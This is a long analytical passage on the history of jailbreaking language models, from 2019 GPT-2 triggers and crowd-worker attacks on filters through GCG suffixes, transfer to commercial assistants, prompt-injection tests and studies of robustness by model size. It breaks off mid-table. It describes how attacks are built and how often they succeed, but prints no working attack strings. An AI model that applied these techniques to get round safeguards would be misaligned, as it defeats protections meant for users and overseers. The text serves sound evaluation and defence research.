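GPT-2, which OpenAI released in 2019, generates text by continuing its input. Unlike a classifier, it has no correct label for an attack to change, so Wallace and colleagues changed the loss. They wrote thirty racist statements and searched for six tokens that made GPT-2 more likely to produce them. The six tokens they found, called a trigger, read as gibberish. They then generated 100 continuations from the trigger alone, read them all, and judged 63 to be explicitly racist. When the prompt was only the name of an ethnic group that also appears in the trigger, the rate was 2 in 100.

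Wallace and colleagues had searched for the trigger using the smallest GPT-2, which has 117 million parameters. When they tried the same trigger on a version with 345 million, 58 of 100 continuations were explicitly racist, compared with 63% for the smaller model. The larger model's racist text was also more fluent. With samples this small, the five-point gap could easily be chance, and the 63% may be slightly off because the categories reported for the smaller model add up to 110%. Still, the larger model shows no sign of being much safer, although the trigger was found using the smaller one.

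This result fits Di Giovanni and Brambilla's direct attacks on two sizes of BERT, where tripling the parameters made little difference by itself. However, this result comes from one trigger and two model sizes, and nobody had trained either model to avoid racist text.

### Writing past a filter

Other researchers relied on people to find attacks. In *Build it Break it Fix it for Dialogue Safety*, Dinan, Humeau and colleagues (2019) built a filter for offensive messages by fine-tuning BERT on comments from Wikipedia discussion pages. They then paid crowd workers to get past it, much as workers on Adversarial NLI tried to fool an inference model. Workers wrote messages that would be unacceptable in a friendly chat with someone they had just met online, and scored a point whenever the filter marked one as safe. They could score up to five points per round, with two tries at each point.

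Workers averaged 4.56 points against the original filter. Dinan and colleagues retrained the filter on 1,000 of the successful messages and had the workers attack it again. The workers' average fell to 2.56 and, after another round, to 1.6. Even the first-round attacks were subtler than offensive messages people wrote with no filter to beat. None of the attacks in a sample contained profanity, compared with 13% of a sample of the other messages, and the attacks relied more on negation, figures of speech and knowledge of the world.

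The workers then got more freedom. They read part of a conversation and wrote the next message, which could be rude as a reply even if it was harmless by itself. When someone mentioned a job at a gas station, one worker replied that their dream was to not work at one. The average score rose again, to 2.89.

That figure may be too low. The workers' messages got past the filters 76.8% of the time in this round, which should give a score of about 4.7 with two tries per point. The success rate and the score agree in the earlier rounds. Either way, the filter was still vulnerable to one kind of attack after being retrained on another.

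An attack here still succeeded by causing a wrong label, and the workers wrote the offensive text themselves. But they did not have to stay close to an original text. In the terms of Gilmer and colleagues, they could submit any input that carried the required payload.

### Goading a chatbot

Dinan and colleagues left the study of chatbots that write their own replies for future work, and two of them soon took it up with others at Facebook. In *Recipes for Safety in Open-domain Chatbots* (2020), Xu, Ju and colleagues asked crowd workers to hold 14-turn conversations with a chatbot and get it to give unsafe replies. They called the method Bot-Adversarial Dialogue and published a shorter account as *Bot-Adversarial Dialogue for Safe Conversational Agents* (2021).

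The workers produced 5,784 conversations. About 40% of all messages were offensive and the bots wrote a third of those, so roughly one bot reply in four was offensive. Workers succeeded more often when the instructions advised them to ask open questions about sensitive topics instead of swearing. They also improved from one conversation to the next and within each conversation. Xu and colleagues think the improvement within conversations came from learning the particular bot's weaknesses.

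Xu and colleagues set aside 180 of these conversations to compare models. Each model wrote a reply to the last message, and three people judged whether the reply was safe.

| Model | Safe replies |
|---|---|
| DialoGPT, 345M parameters | 52.8% |
| DialoGPT with a minimum reply length | 61.7% |
| GPT-2 Large | 59.4% |
| BlenderBot, 2.7B parameters | 55.0% |
| BlenderBot trained to change the subject (three versions) | 68.3% to 78.3% |
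| BlenderBot with a filter trained on the new conversations | 94.4% |

BlenderBot had almost eight times as many parameters as DialoGPT and was about equally easy to provoke. The two also differed in training data, so the comparison doesn't isolate the effect of size. Requiring DialoGPT to write longer replies, as BlenderBot did, raised its score by nine points, more than any gap between the unprotected models. Each model was judged on 180 replies, so most of those gaps could be chance.

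The filter did best, but it was trained on conversations collected in the same way as the test conversations. The versions of BlenderBot that changed the subject are more relevant to the history of jailbreaks because they used a simple form of refusal training. Xu and colleagues ran a safety classifier over BlenderBot's training conversations. Wherever it flagged a message or the reply to it, they replaced the reply with an offer to talk about something else, such as paddleboarding. After training on the altered conversations, BlenderBot needed no filter in use, and the best version produced roughly half the share of unsafe replies.

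### One language model against another

Perez and colleagues at DeepMind used a language model to do the workers' job. They had Gopher, DeepMind's 280-billion-parameter model, attack a chatbot built on the same model. Gopher wrote a question, the chatbot replied, and a third model classified the reply as offensive or not. They had trained this classifier on the Bot-Adversarial Dialogue conversations.

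In the simplest version, the attacker continued a list headed "List of questions to ask someone". It produced half a million different questions, and the judge marked 18,444 of the replies (3.7%) as offensive. Perez and colleagues then used reinforcement learning, rewarding the attacker for questions that drew offensive replies and penalizing it for straying too far from its earlier way of writing. With the strongest penalty they tried, 13.9% of questions drew offensive replies, close to the 11.7% for opening questions by Xu and colleagues' crowd workers. With the weakest, 42.3% did, but the questions became repetitive. Most contained the word "invisible", because asking the chatbot what it would do if nobody could see it tended to draw replies about things like spying on people.

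The judge's labels matched human labels 84.5% of the time on the Bot-Adversarial Dialogue data. When it flags only 3.7% of replies, a good part of those flags could be false alarms, even if the false-alarm rate is low. Reinforcement learning can make this worse because the attacker gets the same reward for a mistaken judgement as for a real failure.

Many of the failures also involved no attack in the ordinary sense. Only 2.3% of the half-million questions were themselves offensive, and the chatbot sometimes answered a friendly question with an insult, which a user could encounter by accident. In longer exchanges, where the attacking model sent repeated provocations, offensive replies became more common as the conversation went on, and one offensive reply made another more likely.

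Perez and colleagues easily found failures in a chatbot with 280 billion parameters, more than 2,000 times as many as the smallest GPT-2. They tested only one size of chatbot, so their results can't show whether larger ones fail less often.

Nine months before ChatGPT, they also warned that outsiders could use language models to attack commercial ones automatically and on a large scale. They pointed out that an attacker needs only one success, while the developer has to defend against every possible input. But they expected a model to be much harder to exploit if its developer attacked it first and fixed the failures before release.

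### Little refusal to overcome

The workers in Xu and colleagues' study and the attacking model in Perez and colleagues' resembled jailbreakers more than TextFooler did, because they could write anything and succeeded when the reply itself was harmful. Wallace and colleagues used the technique closest to the later automated jailbreaks, optimising a meaningless string to make harmful text more likely.

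The harm in these experiments was mostly offensive language. Perez and colleagues also searched for leaks of private information, but none of the experiments measured whether a chatbot would give competent help with a crime. A weak model can produce insults as easily as a strong one, so a model's competence mattered little in these tests.

The larger gap was in refusal, since GPT-2 had not been trained to refuse anything. The Gopher chatbot's polite behavior came from a prompt that described a polite and respectful assistant and included a sample conversation where it declined to give political opinions. Some of the chatbot's replies mentioned that rule and then broke it. Perez and colleagues recommended adding more examples of refusals to the prompt or the training data.

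The BlenderBot that changed the subject had some training of this kind, and it still gave unsafe replies to between 22% and 32% of the test conversations. But the test was a static benchmark made from conversations that workers had held with a variety of models, so nobody was responding to this BlenderBot's evasions. Someone who wanted an answer would have ignored the offer to discuss paddleboarding and asked again in different words.

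Before mid-2022, very little public evidence existed on how well trained refusal would withstand people determined to get past it. In *Red Teaming Language Models to Reduce Harms*, Ganguli, Lovitt and colleagues (2022) released what was, to their knowledge, the only collection of attacks on a model trained with human feedback to be safe.

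## Older attacks fail on chat models and a stronger one succeeds

By 2023 several chat models were free to download, so researchers could run white-box attacks on them. In June, Carlini and colleagues tried two search methods from the earlier literature and had almost no success against Vicuna, an open chat model. In July, Zou, Wang and colleagues jailbroke Vicuna almost every time in *Universal and Transferable Adversarial Attacks on Aligned Language Models*, using a search developed from the 2019 method for finding universal triggers. Together, the two papers show that a weak attack can easily make a model look robust.

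### Two older searches

GBDA, from 2021, gives each position in the attack a set of probabilities over the vocabulary, adjusts them by gradient descent, and then chooses actual tokens. ARCA, from 2023, swaps one token at a time, as the 2019 search did, but estimates the effect of each swap more carefully. Carlini and colleagues did not run the 2019 search, which they considered weaker than ARCA.

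Each trial started from a harmless conversation, and the attack had to make the model begin its reply with a chosen piece of toxic text, one to three tokens long. The attack could add 30 tokens to the user's message, before or after the question. It could not change the marker that followed the message, so it never controlled the last tokens before the reply. It targeted only the opening of the reply because a model that begins with harmful text usually continues in the same way.

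| Model | ARCA, tokens before question | ARCA, tokens after | GBDA, tokens before | GBDA, tokens after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 | 67% | 84% | 12% | 16% |
| LLaMA | 2% | 61% | 1% | 10% |
| Vicuna | 6% | 8% | 0% | 1% |

GPT-2 had no chat or safety training. The LLaMA model could chat but had no safety training either. Vicuna is a LLaMA model that its developers fine-tuned on conversations with ChatGPT, and this training also taught it to refuse requests.

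ARCA's results are doubtful evidence that safety training is a strong defence. With the added tokens after the question, its success rate fell from 61% on LLaMA, which nobody had trained to refuse, to 8% on Vicuna. But with the tokens before the question, it succeeded only 2% of the time even on LLaMA, so something other than refusal must have defeated the attack, probably the distance between the tokens and the reply.

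The judge only checked for the toxic words, which slightly favoured the attacker. In one case Vicuna's output contained an insult, followed by a disclaimer that it was kidding and that its developers had programmed it to be polite. Carlini and colleagues found fewer than ten such doubtful cases in the replies they inspected.

### Tests with a known answer

Carlini and colleagues thought the low success rates on Vicuna could mean either that the model was robust or that the attacks were too weak to find its failures. To find out which, they built puzzles that they knew had solutions.

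GPT-2 almost always continues a text ending in "Barack" with "Obama", but a few openings change that, such as one that introduces a first name in square brackets, which makes GPT-2 close the bracket instead. Carlini and colleagues took many such texts from Wikipedia and put every possible token sequence of a given length in front of each one, or a random million sequences when there were too many to try. For each text, they picked the continuation that came up least often. The attack then had to find any sequence that produced it. Brute force had already found one, so a failure could only mean that the attack's search was too weak.

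ARCA solved 11.1% of the puzzles and GBDA solved 3.1%. Carlini and colleagues also let the attacks use more tokens than the known solution needed, which makes a puzzle easier because more sequences will work. With twice as many tokens, ARCA solved 14.6%. With ten times as many, ARCA solved 30.6% and GBDA 9.5%, so both still failed on most of the puzzles.

These figures don't measure how many jailbreaks ARCA missed on Vicuna. The puzzles used only GPT-2, because brute force on a larger model would have taken too much compute, and the target continuations were harmless. The puzzles were also designed to be hard, with the rare continuation appearing about once in a million sequences. On the toxic-text task, where Carlini and colleagues had not selected for rarity, ARCA succeeded against GPT-2 84% of the time. But safety training is meant to make harmful replies rare, and the puzzles show that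 these searches usually fail when solutions are rare.

### The same task with pictures

Some chat models accept images as well as text. They convert a picture into embeddings and process these together with the embeddings of the user's words. Pixel values vary almost continuously, so gradient descent can adjust the whole picture a little at a time, whereas a search over text has to replace one token with another.

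Carlini and colleagues searched for images that would make four open models produce toxic text, and succeeded in 100% of cases on every model. One, Mini GPT-4, passes its images to Vicuna, whose weights its builders had left unchanged. The language model that had resisted ARCA therefore failed every time when the attacker could use images. In one example, an altered image got a model to offer advice on getting away with murder. The advice was poor, which Carlini and colleagues attributed to the model's limited competence.

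They conjectured from these results that a better text search would also get harmful output from chat models. That doesn't necessarily follow, because an image can produce embeddings that don't correspond to any word, and there may not be a string of ordinary tokens that has the same effect.

Schwinn and colleagues later dropped the picture and adjusted the embeddings of a text prompt directly. Under this attack, Llama 2 7B Chat began its reply to every harmful request they tried by agreeing. The attack ran several orders of magnitude faster than searches over tokens, but it requires access to the model's weights. The result makes it hard to believe that Llama 2's refusals were deeply robust, but it doesn't show whether a user could defeat them by typing.

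### A month later

Zou and colleagues confirmed the conjecture for typed text. Their method, Greedy Coordinate Gradient (GCG), adds a suffix to a harmful request and improves the suffix with the gradient-guided token search that Wallace and colleagues used in 2019. GCG differs from earlier versions of this search in three broad ways. At each step it considers changes anywhere in the suffix, whereas the most similar earlier method, AutoPrompt (2020), picks one position in advance. It looks for a suffix that makes the model begin its reply by agreeing to the request. It can also search for one suffix that works on many requests and several models at once.

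The tests compared GCG with older methods on two models with 7 billion parameters. In the "exact text" task, the model had to output a given harmful string word for word. In the other two tasks, any reasonable attempt to carry out a harmful request counted as a success, a fairly lenient standard. Each rate below is based on 100 strings or requests.

| Model and search | Exact text | Suffix tuned to each request | One suffix on new requests |
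|---|---|---|---|
| Vicuna, GBDA | 0% | 4% | 6% |
| Vicuna, AutoPrompt | 25% | 95% | 98% |
| Vicuna, GCG | 88% | 99% | 98% |
| Llama 2 Chat, GBDA | 0% | 0% | 0% |
| Llama 2 Chat, AutoPrompt | 3% | 45% | 35% |
| Llama 2 Chat, GCG | 57% | 56% | 84% |

GBDA did about as badly as it had in June. Surprisingly, AutoPrompt, which is two years older than ChatGPT, jailbroke Vicuna as reliably as the new method did. Much of the change between June and July therefore came from the goal of the attack. Carlini and colleagues had asked for a particular toxic phrase in the middle of a friendly conversation. Zou and colleagues left the harmful request in the prompt, so the suffix only had to get the model to agree. When the attack had to make Vicuna produce exact text, which is closer to the June task, AutoPrompt succeeded only 25% of the time. The new method's better search made the most difference on that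 task and on Llama 2, where it raised success on new requests from 35% to 84%.

The older methods carried over to chat models only after some changes. One of them worked well on a chat model that was easier to attack once researchers gave it a suitable target, but the harder model also needed a modest improvement to the search.

Zou and colleagues suggest two reasons why nobody had done this earlier. One is that text researchers had concentrated on fooling classifiers, where an altered text must keep its correct label and gibberish therefore proves little. The other is that models had only recently become capable enough for forbidden answers to be worth extracting. The first reason can only be a partial explanation, because the 2019 triggers were already gibberish and had drawn racist text from GPT-2. But GPT-2 had no refusals to overcome, so nobody had a reason to make agreement the target.

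The results for Llama 2 also show that an attack's success rate can depend heavily on how researchers run it. GCG succeeded on 56% of requests when it tuned a separate suffix to each one. A single suffix tuned on 25 requests together worked on 84% of requests not used in the tuning. The two sets of requests were different, which may explain some of the gap, but the first experiment alone would probably have made Llama 2 seem much safer than it was.

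### Transfer to commercial models

OpenAI, Anthropic and Google kept the weights of their main assistants private, so Zou and colleagues could not run the search on those models. Instead, they used transfer attacks, with suffixes they had found on Vicuna and Guanaco, another open chat model. They tried 388 harmful requests on each assistant.

| Model | Request alone | One suffix | Any of four suffixes |
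|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5 | 1.8% | 47.4% | 86.6% |
| GPT-4 | 8.0% | 29.1% | 46.9% |
| Claude 1 | 0.0% | 37.6% | 47.9% |
| Claude 2 | 0.0% | 1.8% | 2.1% |
| PaLM 2 | 0.0% | 36.1% | 66.0% |

The text of Zou and colleagues' paper gives an attack success rate of 53.6% for GPT-4, but its table gives 46.9%. Google's PaLM 2 was tested more harshly than the other models because the researchers checked eight of its replies to each prompt and counted the attack as a success if any of them complied.

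The newer model from each company resisted the attacks better than the older one. Zou and colleagues acknowledged that this counts somewhat against the idea that attacks will always succeed, but they cautioned that the models used in the search may have made GPT-3.5 look especially weak and Claude 2 especially strong. Vicuna, one of those models, was trained on ChatGPT's replies, and research on images had shown that attacks transfer unusually well between a model and its imitators. They proposed building similar imitations of Claude and GPT-4 to see whether the attacks would succeed more often. They also suspected that Claude's chat interface used a separate filter to screen messages before they reached the model.

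Zou and colleagues did get Claude 2 to comply with a harmful request by combining a suffix with some manual preparation. The 2.1% measures how well four suffixes made for other models worked on Claude 2, and nobody in this experiment searched for suffixes using Claude 2 itself.

Some of the failures on other models had little to do with refusal. Joining three suffixes into one long string raised the success rate to 79.6% on GPT-3.5 but lowered it to 24.2% on GPT-4, which more often failed to understand the longer prompt and asked the user to clarify. In another test, one of the researchers manually reworded the requests that had failed on GPT-3.5, spending no more than 30 seconds on each. Nearly all of them then worked.

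As the program kept improving a suffix against the open models, the suffix's success on other models rose at first and then fell. Past a certain point, the suffix was exploiting quirks of the open models, much as a classifier can overfit its training data.

### How universal were the suffixes?

Meade, Patel and Reddy (2024), in *Universal Adversarial Triggers Are Not Universal*, reran GCG and tested transfer among 13 open models, which they grouped by safety training. Developers had trained the Llama 2, Gemma and Starling models on human or automated preferences between replies, a family of methods that includes reinforcement learning from human feedback. The other models had learned only from examples of good replies, as Vicuna had.

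Meade and colleagues ran the search three times for each combination of source models. They measured how much each suffix raised the share of harmful replies and averaged the three results. Suffixes from Vicuna and Guanaco transferred to some of the models that had learned only from examples. On Gemma 7B, Llama 2 7B and one of the Starling models, the average increase was zero. Suffixes did not even transfer reliably between the 7-billion and 13-billion-parameter versions of Llama 2.

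Meade and colleagues say their results don't contradict those of Zou and colleagues. They reproduced the transfer to GPT-3.5 but saw little on GPT-4, and they note that OpenAI could have patched both models in the meantime. Much of the difference between the results comes from what each team reported. Zou and colleagues gave the best of several suffixes, or counted a request as broken if any suffix worked, while Meade and colleagues gave an average. If three searches produce suffixes that work 0%, 0% and 60% of the time, the average is 20% and the best is 60%. An attacker can use just the best suffix, but the average is more useful for judging whether the method works reliably.

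The studies also used different methods to judge whether an attack had succeeded. Meade and colleagues had a separate model classify the replies because they considered the earlier method, matching refusal phrases, too brittle. Tan, Li and colleagues (2025) later compared these two kinds of judge on the same attacks in *The Resurgence of GCG Adversarial Attacks on Large Language Models*. On a small Qwen model, the success rate was 93.3% with phrase matching and 62.6% with a judge that assessed the meaning of each reply.

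Meade and colleagues also made the bolder claim that preference-trained models are extremely hard to jailbreak even when the search runs directly on them. On Llama 2 13B, suffixes found this way raised the share of harmful replies by only 4 percentage points on average. However, they used only one kind of attack, and two of the three searches on that model had found nothing when they reached the 24-hour limit. They argue, reasonably, that 24 hours of their computing power is more than an ordinary attacker can afford. But as with the June results, failed searches don't show that the model has few weaknesses. With the same method, Zou and colleagues had reached a success rate of 84% on the 7-billion-parameter Llama 2, and the embedding attack on that model had never failed.

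Meade and colleagues' comparison between the two kinds of training is more reliable, because every model faced the same attack. Several models looked almost equally safe when given plain harmful requests. One trained on Llama 2's replies gave harmful answers 0.2% of the time, compared with 0% for Llama 2 7B and 1% for Starling, but under attack it was far easier to jailbreak than either. Vicuna is also in the group that is easier to jailbreak, so ARCA's success rate of only 8% was against one of the less robust chat models available.

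The final version of the paper, *Investigating Adversarial Trigger Transfer in Large Language Models* (Meade, Patel and Reddy, 2025), softened the claim in the original title. It describes the suffixes as "not consistently transferable", which fits both teams' results.

### When a suffix transfers

Ball, Hasrati and colleagues (2025), in *Toward Understanding the Transferability of Adversarial Suffixes in Large Language Models*, looked for the causes of this inconsistency. They ran GCG 100 times on each of 100 harmful requests, which gave 10,000 suffixes for each of four small open models. Some suffixes failed on the request they were made for but worked on others. Suffixes made on Llama 3.2, the harder of the two to jailbreak, worked better on Qwen than Qwen's did on Llama 3.2.

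Their explanation uses an earlier finding about the numbers that a model computes as it reads a prompt, called its activations. If one averages the activations for harmful requests and subtracts the average for harmless ones, the result is a direction v that has a lot to do with refusal. Adding v makes a model refuse harmless requests, and removing it makes the model comply with harmful ones. Let a be the activations for a request and a′ the activations for the same request with a suffix. The suffix's push away from refusal is

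a · v − a′ · v.

Suffixes with a larger push transferred more often, and requests that started less far along v were easier to jailbreak. Similarity in meaning between the original request and the new one hardly mattered.

This is some evidence that refusal inside these models works partly like a two-way classification, and that a suffix moves a request from one side to the other. If so, jailbreaking a chat model with a suffix is more like flipping a classifier's label than their different outputs suggest. The similarity is only partial, because changes in other directions also affected success, by amounts that varied between models.

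### Do such attacks still work?

Success rates in recent tests vary widely. Tan and colleagues ran GCG on three newer open models and judged the replies by their meaning. The attack succeeded on 62.6% of harmful requests with a Qwen model of half a billion parameters, 39.9% with a Llama 3.2 of one billion, and 4.0% with OpenAI's GPT-OSS-20B. They concluded that larger models are more robust, but the three models also come from different companies and differ in their training. To save computing time, Tan and colleagues tried roughly a thirteenth as many candidate suffixes as Zou and colleagues had. That search may be adequate for the smallest model but much too short for GPT-OSS-20B, which is 40 times the size. The rate for GPT-OSS-20B also depended on the type of request, rising to 12.3% on requests for harmful computer code.

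By contrast, *SALSA* (2026) describes an attack that learns from suffixes made on other models, and reports success rates of 100% on recent open models, including Llama 3.2 3B and a 24-billion-parameter Mistral model. Recent safety training alone evidently did not stop it.

*Assessing Automated Prompt Injection Attacks in Agentic Environments* (Hofer, Debenedetti and Tramèr, 2026) tested prompt injections (instructions hidden in material such as emails) rather than jailbreaks. An attack counted as successful only if the assistant carried out the hidden instruction, for example by sending a message. On Qwen3-4B, an open model, GCG succeeded 24.1% of the time. A black-box attack, in which one language model writes an injection and revises it based on the result, succeeded 45.2% of the time.

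In principle, a white-box attacker should do at least as well as one without access to the weights, because it can use the weights or ignore them. GCG, the white-box attack, did worse, which suggests a weakness in its search. Hofer and colleagues attribute the gap to GCG's unstable progress when run with a reasonable amount of computation. Testing Qwen3-4B with GCG alone would have revealed about half of the vulnerability that the other attack exposed.

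Injections that Hofer and colleagues made on small open models did not transfer to GPT-5. The black-box attack, run directly against GPT-5, succeeded about 5% of the time. GPT-5 does seem much harder to attack than the small models, but a team that had tried only transfer attacks might have concluded that GPT-5 was safe from automated injection.

These results fit a wider change in where strong attacks come from. With image classifiers, a program with access to the weights could reliably find worse failures than a person could. Rando and colleagues point out that the best attacks on language models now often come from human experts, who use role play, long conversations or persuasion. They add that these tactics are hard to express as an objective for a program to optimise. In *The Attacker Moves Second* (2025), published two years after GCG, Nasr, Carlini and colleagues still call gradient-based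 attacks on text unreliable.

### Reading a low attack success rate

An attack success rate is a lower limit on how vulnerable a model is. If an attack works on 56% of requests, then at least 56% of them have a jailbreak, and a better attack can only raise that figure. A high rate therefore shows that a model is vulnerable, provided the judge is sound, but a low rate could mean either that the model is robust or that the attack is weak. The better the attack is at finding jailbreaks that exist, the more strongly a low rate suggests robustness.

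Take a single request, and let d be the probability that the attack finds a jailbreak if there is one. Suppose that before the test it seemed equally likely that a jailbreak exists and that none does. If the attack fails, the probability that none exists becomes

1 / (1 + (1 − d)) = 1 / (2 − d).

When an attack that finds 95% of existing jailbreaks fails, the probability that the model has none rises from 50% to about 95%, so the failure is strong evidence. With an attack that finds 11%, the share of puzzles that ARCA solved, it rises only to 53%. The puzzles were not jailbreaks, so the 11% is only an illustration, but few studies of chat models report any estimate of the share of jailbreaks their attacks find.

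Researchers can roughly estimate d by running the attack on cases where they know it should succeed, as Carlini and colleagues did with their puzzles. They can also try several unrelated attacks and raise the attack budget until the success rate stops climbing. Without such checks, low success rates have often been misleading. Nasr and colleagues re-tested twelve defences for language models, most of which had near-zero attack success rates in their original evaluations. Stronger attacks beat most of the twelve more than 90% of the time.

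A low attack success rate is still evidence that a model resists people who only copy published attacks. Someone who pasted a published suffix into Claude 2 in the summer of 2023 would almost always have failed, and many would-be misusers will never try anything more. A low rate can also support a comparison between models if they faced the same attack and it worked well on some of them. Among the models Meade and colleagues tested, the preference-trained ones took more effort to break.

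Corrections may also come more slowly than they used to. Researchers broke more than 50 published defences for image classifiers by designing attacks for each one. *Adversarial Alignment for LLMs Requires Simpler, Reproducible, and More Measurable Objectives* (2025) predicts that this is unlikely to happen again with language models, because the models are expensive to run, the attacks are inefficient, and many outside researchers lack the money or incentive to repeat the tests. Some low attack success rates may therefore go unchallenged because nobody has tried a stronger attack.

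## Red teaming by model size from 2022 to 2026

Shortly before ChatGPT appeared, Ganguli and colleagues at Anthropic tested whether larger assistants are harder to attack. They hired 324 crowdworkers for red teaming, or attacking a system to find its failures. The models that Anthropic had trained with human feedback to avoid harm became harder to attack as they grew. Later researchers have variously found that as models grow, attack success stays the same, falls steeply, or rises and then falls.

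### Three sizes and four versions

The models had 2.7 billion, 13 billion and 52 billion parameters. Anthropic made four versions of each, one without any safety measure and three with one:

- a plain model, whose prompt contained a single sample conversation;
- a prompted model, which learned from fourteen sample conversations with a helpful, honest and harmless assistant;
- a rejection-sampling model, which wrote 16 replies and showed the worker only the two that a separate "preference model" scored as least harmful;
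- a reinforcement-learning model, which Anthropic trained to write replies that the preference model would score highly.

Workers held short conversations without knowing which version they were talking to. At each turn they saw two replies and chose the more harmful one, and at the end they rated their own success from 0 to 4. They made 38,961 attacks, and about 50 people made roughly 80% of them.

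Ganguli and colleagues measured the outcome in two ways. The first was the preference model's harmlessness score for the worst reply in each conversation. By this measure, the reinforcement-learning models became clearly harder to attack as they got larger, while the other three versions showed a flat trend. The second was the workers' own ratings, which showed no clear trend for any version.

The harmlessness score isn't a neutral measure of the reinforcement-learning models, because Anthropic had trained them to raise this kind of score. The preference model used in training also grew from 2.7 billion parameters for the smallest assistant to 52 billion for the largest, so some of the improvement may have come from a better preference model. But the workers' ratings were noisy enough to hide a real trend. When three reviewers rated 1,000 of the conversations again, agreement was only 0.32,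 where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect.

The prompted models' results are a reason for caution about static tests. Anthropic had earlier found that the sample conversations made its models, especially the largest, less toxic on a fixed set of prompts. But the prompted models did no better than the plain ones against workers who could change their approach. Anthropic's staff also found attacks that do not appear in the crowdworkers' data. In one, they asked a reinforcement-learning model to enter "4chan mode", named after an internet forum known for offensive posts, and it complied.

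Ganguli and colleagues credited earlier work in which people wrote test cases to break text classifiers. They distinguished their attacks from adversarial examples that programs find by searching, which often look arbitrary and unintelligible to people. Their results therefore don't show whether larger models better resist such optimised strings, which became a practical way to jailbreak assistants a year later.

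### No trend within families

In *HarmBench*, Mazeika, Phan and colleagues (2024) ran 18 attack methods against 33 models and defences. They used the same requests and judge throughout, had models always choose the most probable next token, and let every reply run to 512 tokens. Length matters because changing it had shifted success rates by up to 30% under older judges that looked for set phrases. Across six families, with models of 7 to 70 billion parameters, they found no correlation between size and robustness, but large differences in robustness between families.

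Two of the families, Meta's Llama 2 Chat and Alibaba's Qwen, cover the whole range of sizes. The figures below are attack success rates on 200 ordinary harmful requests. PAIR uses one language model to write a jailbreak and revise it based on the reply. AutoDAN starts from human-written jailbreaks and evolves them by mixing and altering their text.

| Model | Plain request | Human-written templates | PAIR | AutoDAN |
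|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 2 7B | 0.0% | 0.1% | 7.5% | 0.5% |
| Llama 2 13B | 0.5% | 0.6% | 15.0% | 0.0% |
| Llama 2 70B | 0.0% | 0.0% | 7.5% | 1.0% |
| Qwen 7B | 7.0% | 28.4% | 58.0% | 62.5% |
| Qwen 14B | 9.5% | 31.5% | 51.5% | 64.5% |
| Qwen 72B | 8.5% | 42.2% | 54.5% | 31.5% |

The smallest Llama 2 was far harder to jailbreak than the largest Qwen. Meta had put Llama 2 through several rounds of manual red teaming and retraining. At the other extreme, Zephyr 7B's developers had tuned it to be helpful without training it to avoid harm, and it complied with 83% of harmful requests made without a jailbreak.

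Most of the Llama 2 rates are too low to show much of a trend. GCG, the suffix search from 2023, succeeded more often, on 34.5%, 28.0% and 36.0% of requests as the model grew. This is a fairly direct challenge to the 2022 result, because Meta had also trained all three sizes with human feedback. Qwen's average was flat, but its largest model was more vulnerable than its smallest to human-written templates and only half as vulnerable to AutoDAN.

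The judge counted any clear attempt to fulfill the request as a successful attack, even if the result would not work, so weak models did not score as safer just because they were less capable. For requests for copyrighted text, the judge instead checked whether the reply contained the actual text. Attack success on these requests rose at the largest model sizes, probably because the smaller models couldn't reproduce the text.

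The evidence against a trend is weaker than it may seem from the count of six families. Of the families with more than one size in the full results, four have only a 7-billion-parameter and a 13-billion-parameter model, and that difference may be too small to reveal a trend. None of the families includes a model as small as Anthropic's smallest.

### A steep fall under published templates

Pal (2026), in *Jailbreaks Are Global or Regional?*, tested a much wider range of model sizes, from half a billion to 671 billion parameters. Pal gave each of twelve models 400 harmful requests twice, once as plain text and once inside published jailbreak templates. An automated judge decided whether each reply did what the request asked, and one person rechecked a tenth of the replies. Eight of the models appear below. In the last column, Pal subtracted the share of replies that were neither clear refusals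 nor clear compliance, as if the judge had wrongly counted them all as successes.

| Model | Plain request | Request in a template | After subtracting unclear replies |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5 0.5B | 11.8% | 70.8% | 39.7% |
| Qwen2.5 7B | 8.8% | 51.2% | 38.9% |
| Qwen2.5 72B | 1.8% | 12.6% | 11.2% |
| Llama 3.2 1B | 16.0% | 65.6% | 40.9% |
| Llama 3.2 3B | 10.6% | 53.8% | 36.4% |
| Llama 3.1 70B | 3.4% | 17.4% | 15.3% |
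| Phi-3.5-mini 3.8B | 4.8% | 25.4% | 16.2% |
| Mixtral 47B | 6.0% | 41.0% | 35.2% |

The small models look far worse in a template, but they also started from a worse position. Pal allowed for this by comparing odds. If a request succeeds with probability p, its odds are

p / (1 − p).

For the smallest Qwen2.5, the templates raised the odds of compliance from 0.134 (a rate of 11.8%) to 2.42 (70.8%), an increase of about 18 times. For the largest, they raised the odds from 0.018 to 0.144, about 8 times. The multiple was between roughly 6 and 18 for all twelve models. When Pal assumed a small and plausible rate of judging errors, the average effect was almost the same for small and large models. Most of the size trend was therefore already present in how readily each model complied with a plain request, before any attack.

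It is less clear that size caused the trend, because the models were also run under different conditions. Pal compressed the models below 8 billion parameters to 4 bits per parameter and ran them on a free cloud service. The larger models ran on commercial services, which may have added their own filters. The small Qwen and Llama models picked each token partly at random, while Phi always picked the most probable one and the hosted models used their providers' default settings.

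The judge was also least reliable where attacks succeeded most often. Its agreement with the human checker, on the usual scale, was 0.91 for the largest Qwen2.5 model and 0.71 for the smallest. Subtracting the unclear replies is a harsh correction, but it removes nearly all of the difference between the half-billion and 7-billion-parameter Qwen2.5 models. The remaining drop is between a compressed model on one system and a hosted model on another. The Llama family shows much the same pattern, and its 70-billion-parameter model also comes from a different generation. Pal did not run the same model both ways, which would have shown how much the setup mattered.

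Compression alone probably does not explain a gap this large. In *Beyond the Tip of Efficiency*, Yi, Cong and colleagues (2025) compared a Qwen2.5 model of 1.5 billion parameters with three compressed versions. Compression did not clearly make the model easier to jailbreak and sometimes made it slightly harder. But they tested only one model and used different compression methods from Pal's.

Two models did not fit the pattern. Microsoft's Phi-3.5-mini ran locally in compressed form and still resisted attacks far better than the other small models. Mistral's Mixtral ran on a commercial service and did much worse than the 70-billion-parameter models. Mixtral uses only about 13 billion of its 47 billion parameters for each token, so by that count it is a mid-sized model. According to Mazeika and colleagues, its developers also took no specific safety measures in training, which seems to explain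 its poor result at least as well as its size does.

Phi's advantage is less certain. In Yi and colleagues' tests, five jailbreak methods succeeded against Phi 29.8% of the time on average, compared with 23.5% for the 3-billion-parameter Llama 3.2.

### A rise and then a fall

The same month, Wu, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *JailBound*, reported a different pattern using attacks tuned to each model. A language model first wrote jailbreak prompts for 169 combinations of harm, setting and tactic. A white-box search then adjusted each prompt's embeddings to make the target more likely to agree and less likely to refuse. Finally, a program replaced the adjusted embeddings with the nearest real tokens, so that the target received ordinary text. These are the success rates on Qwen2.5:

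| Parameters | Before the search | After the search |
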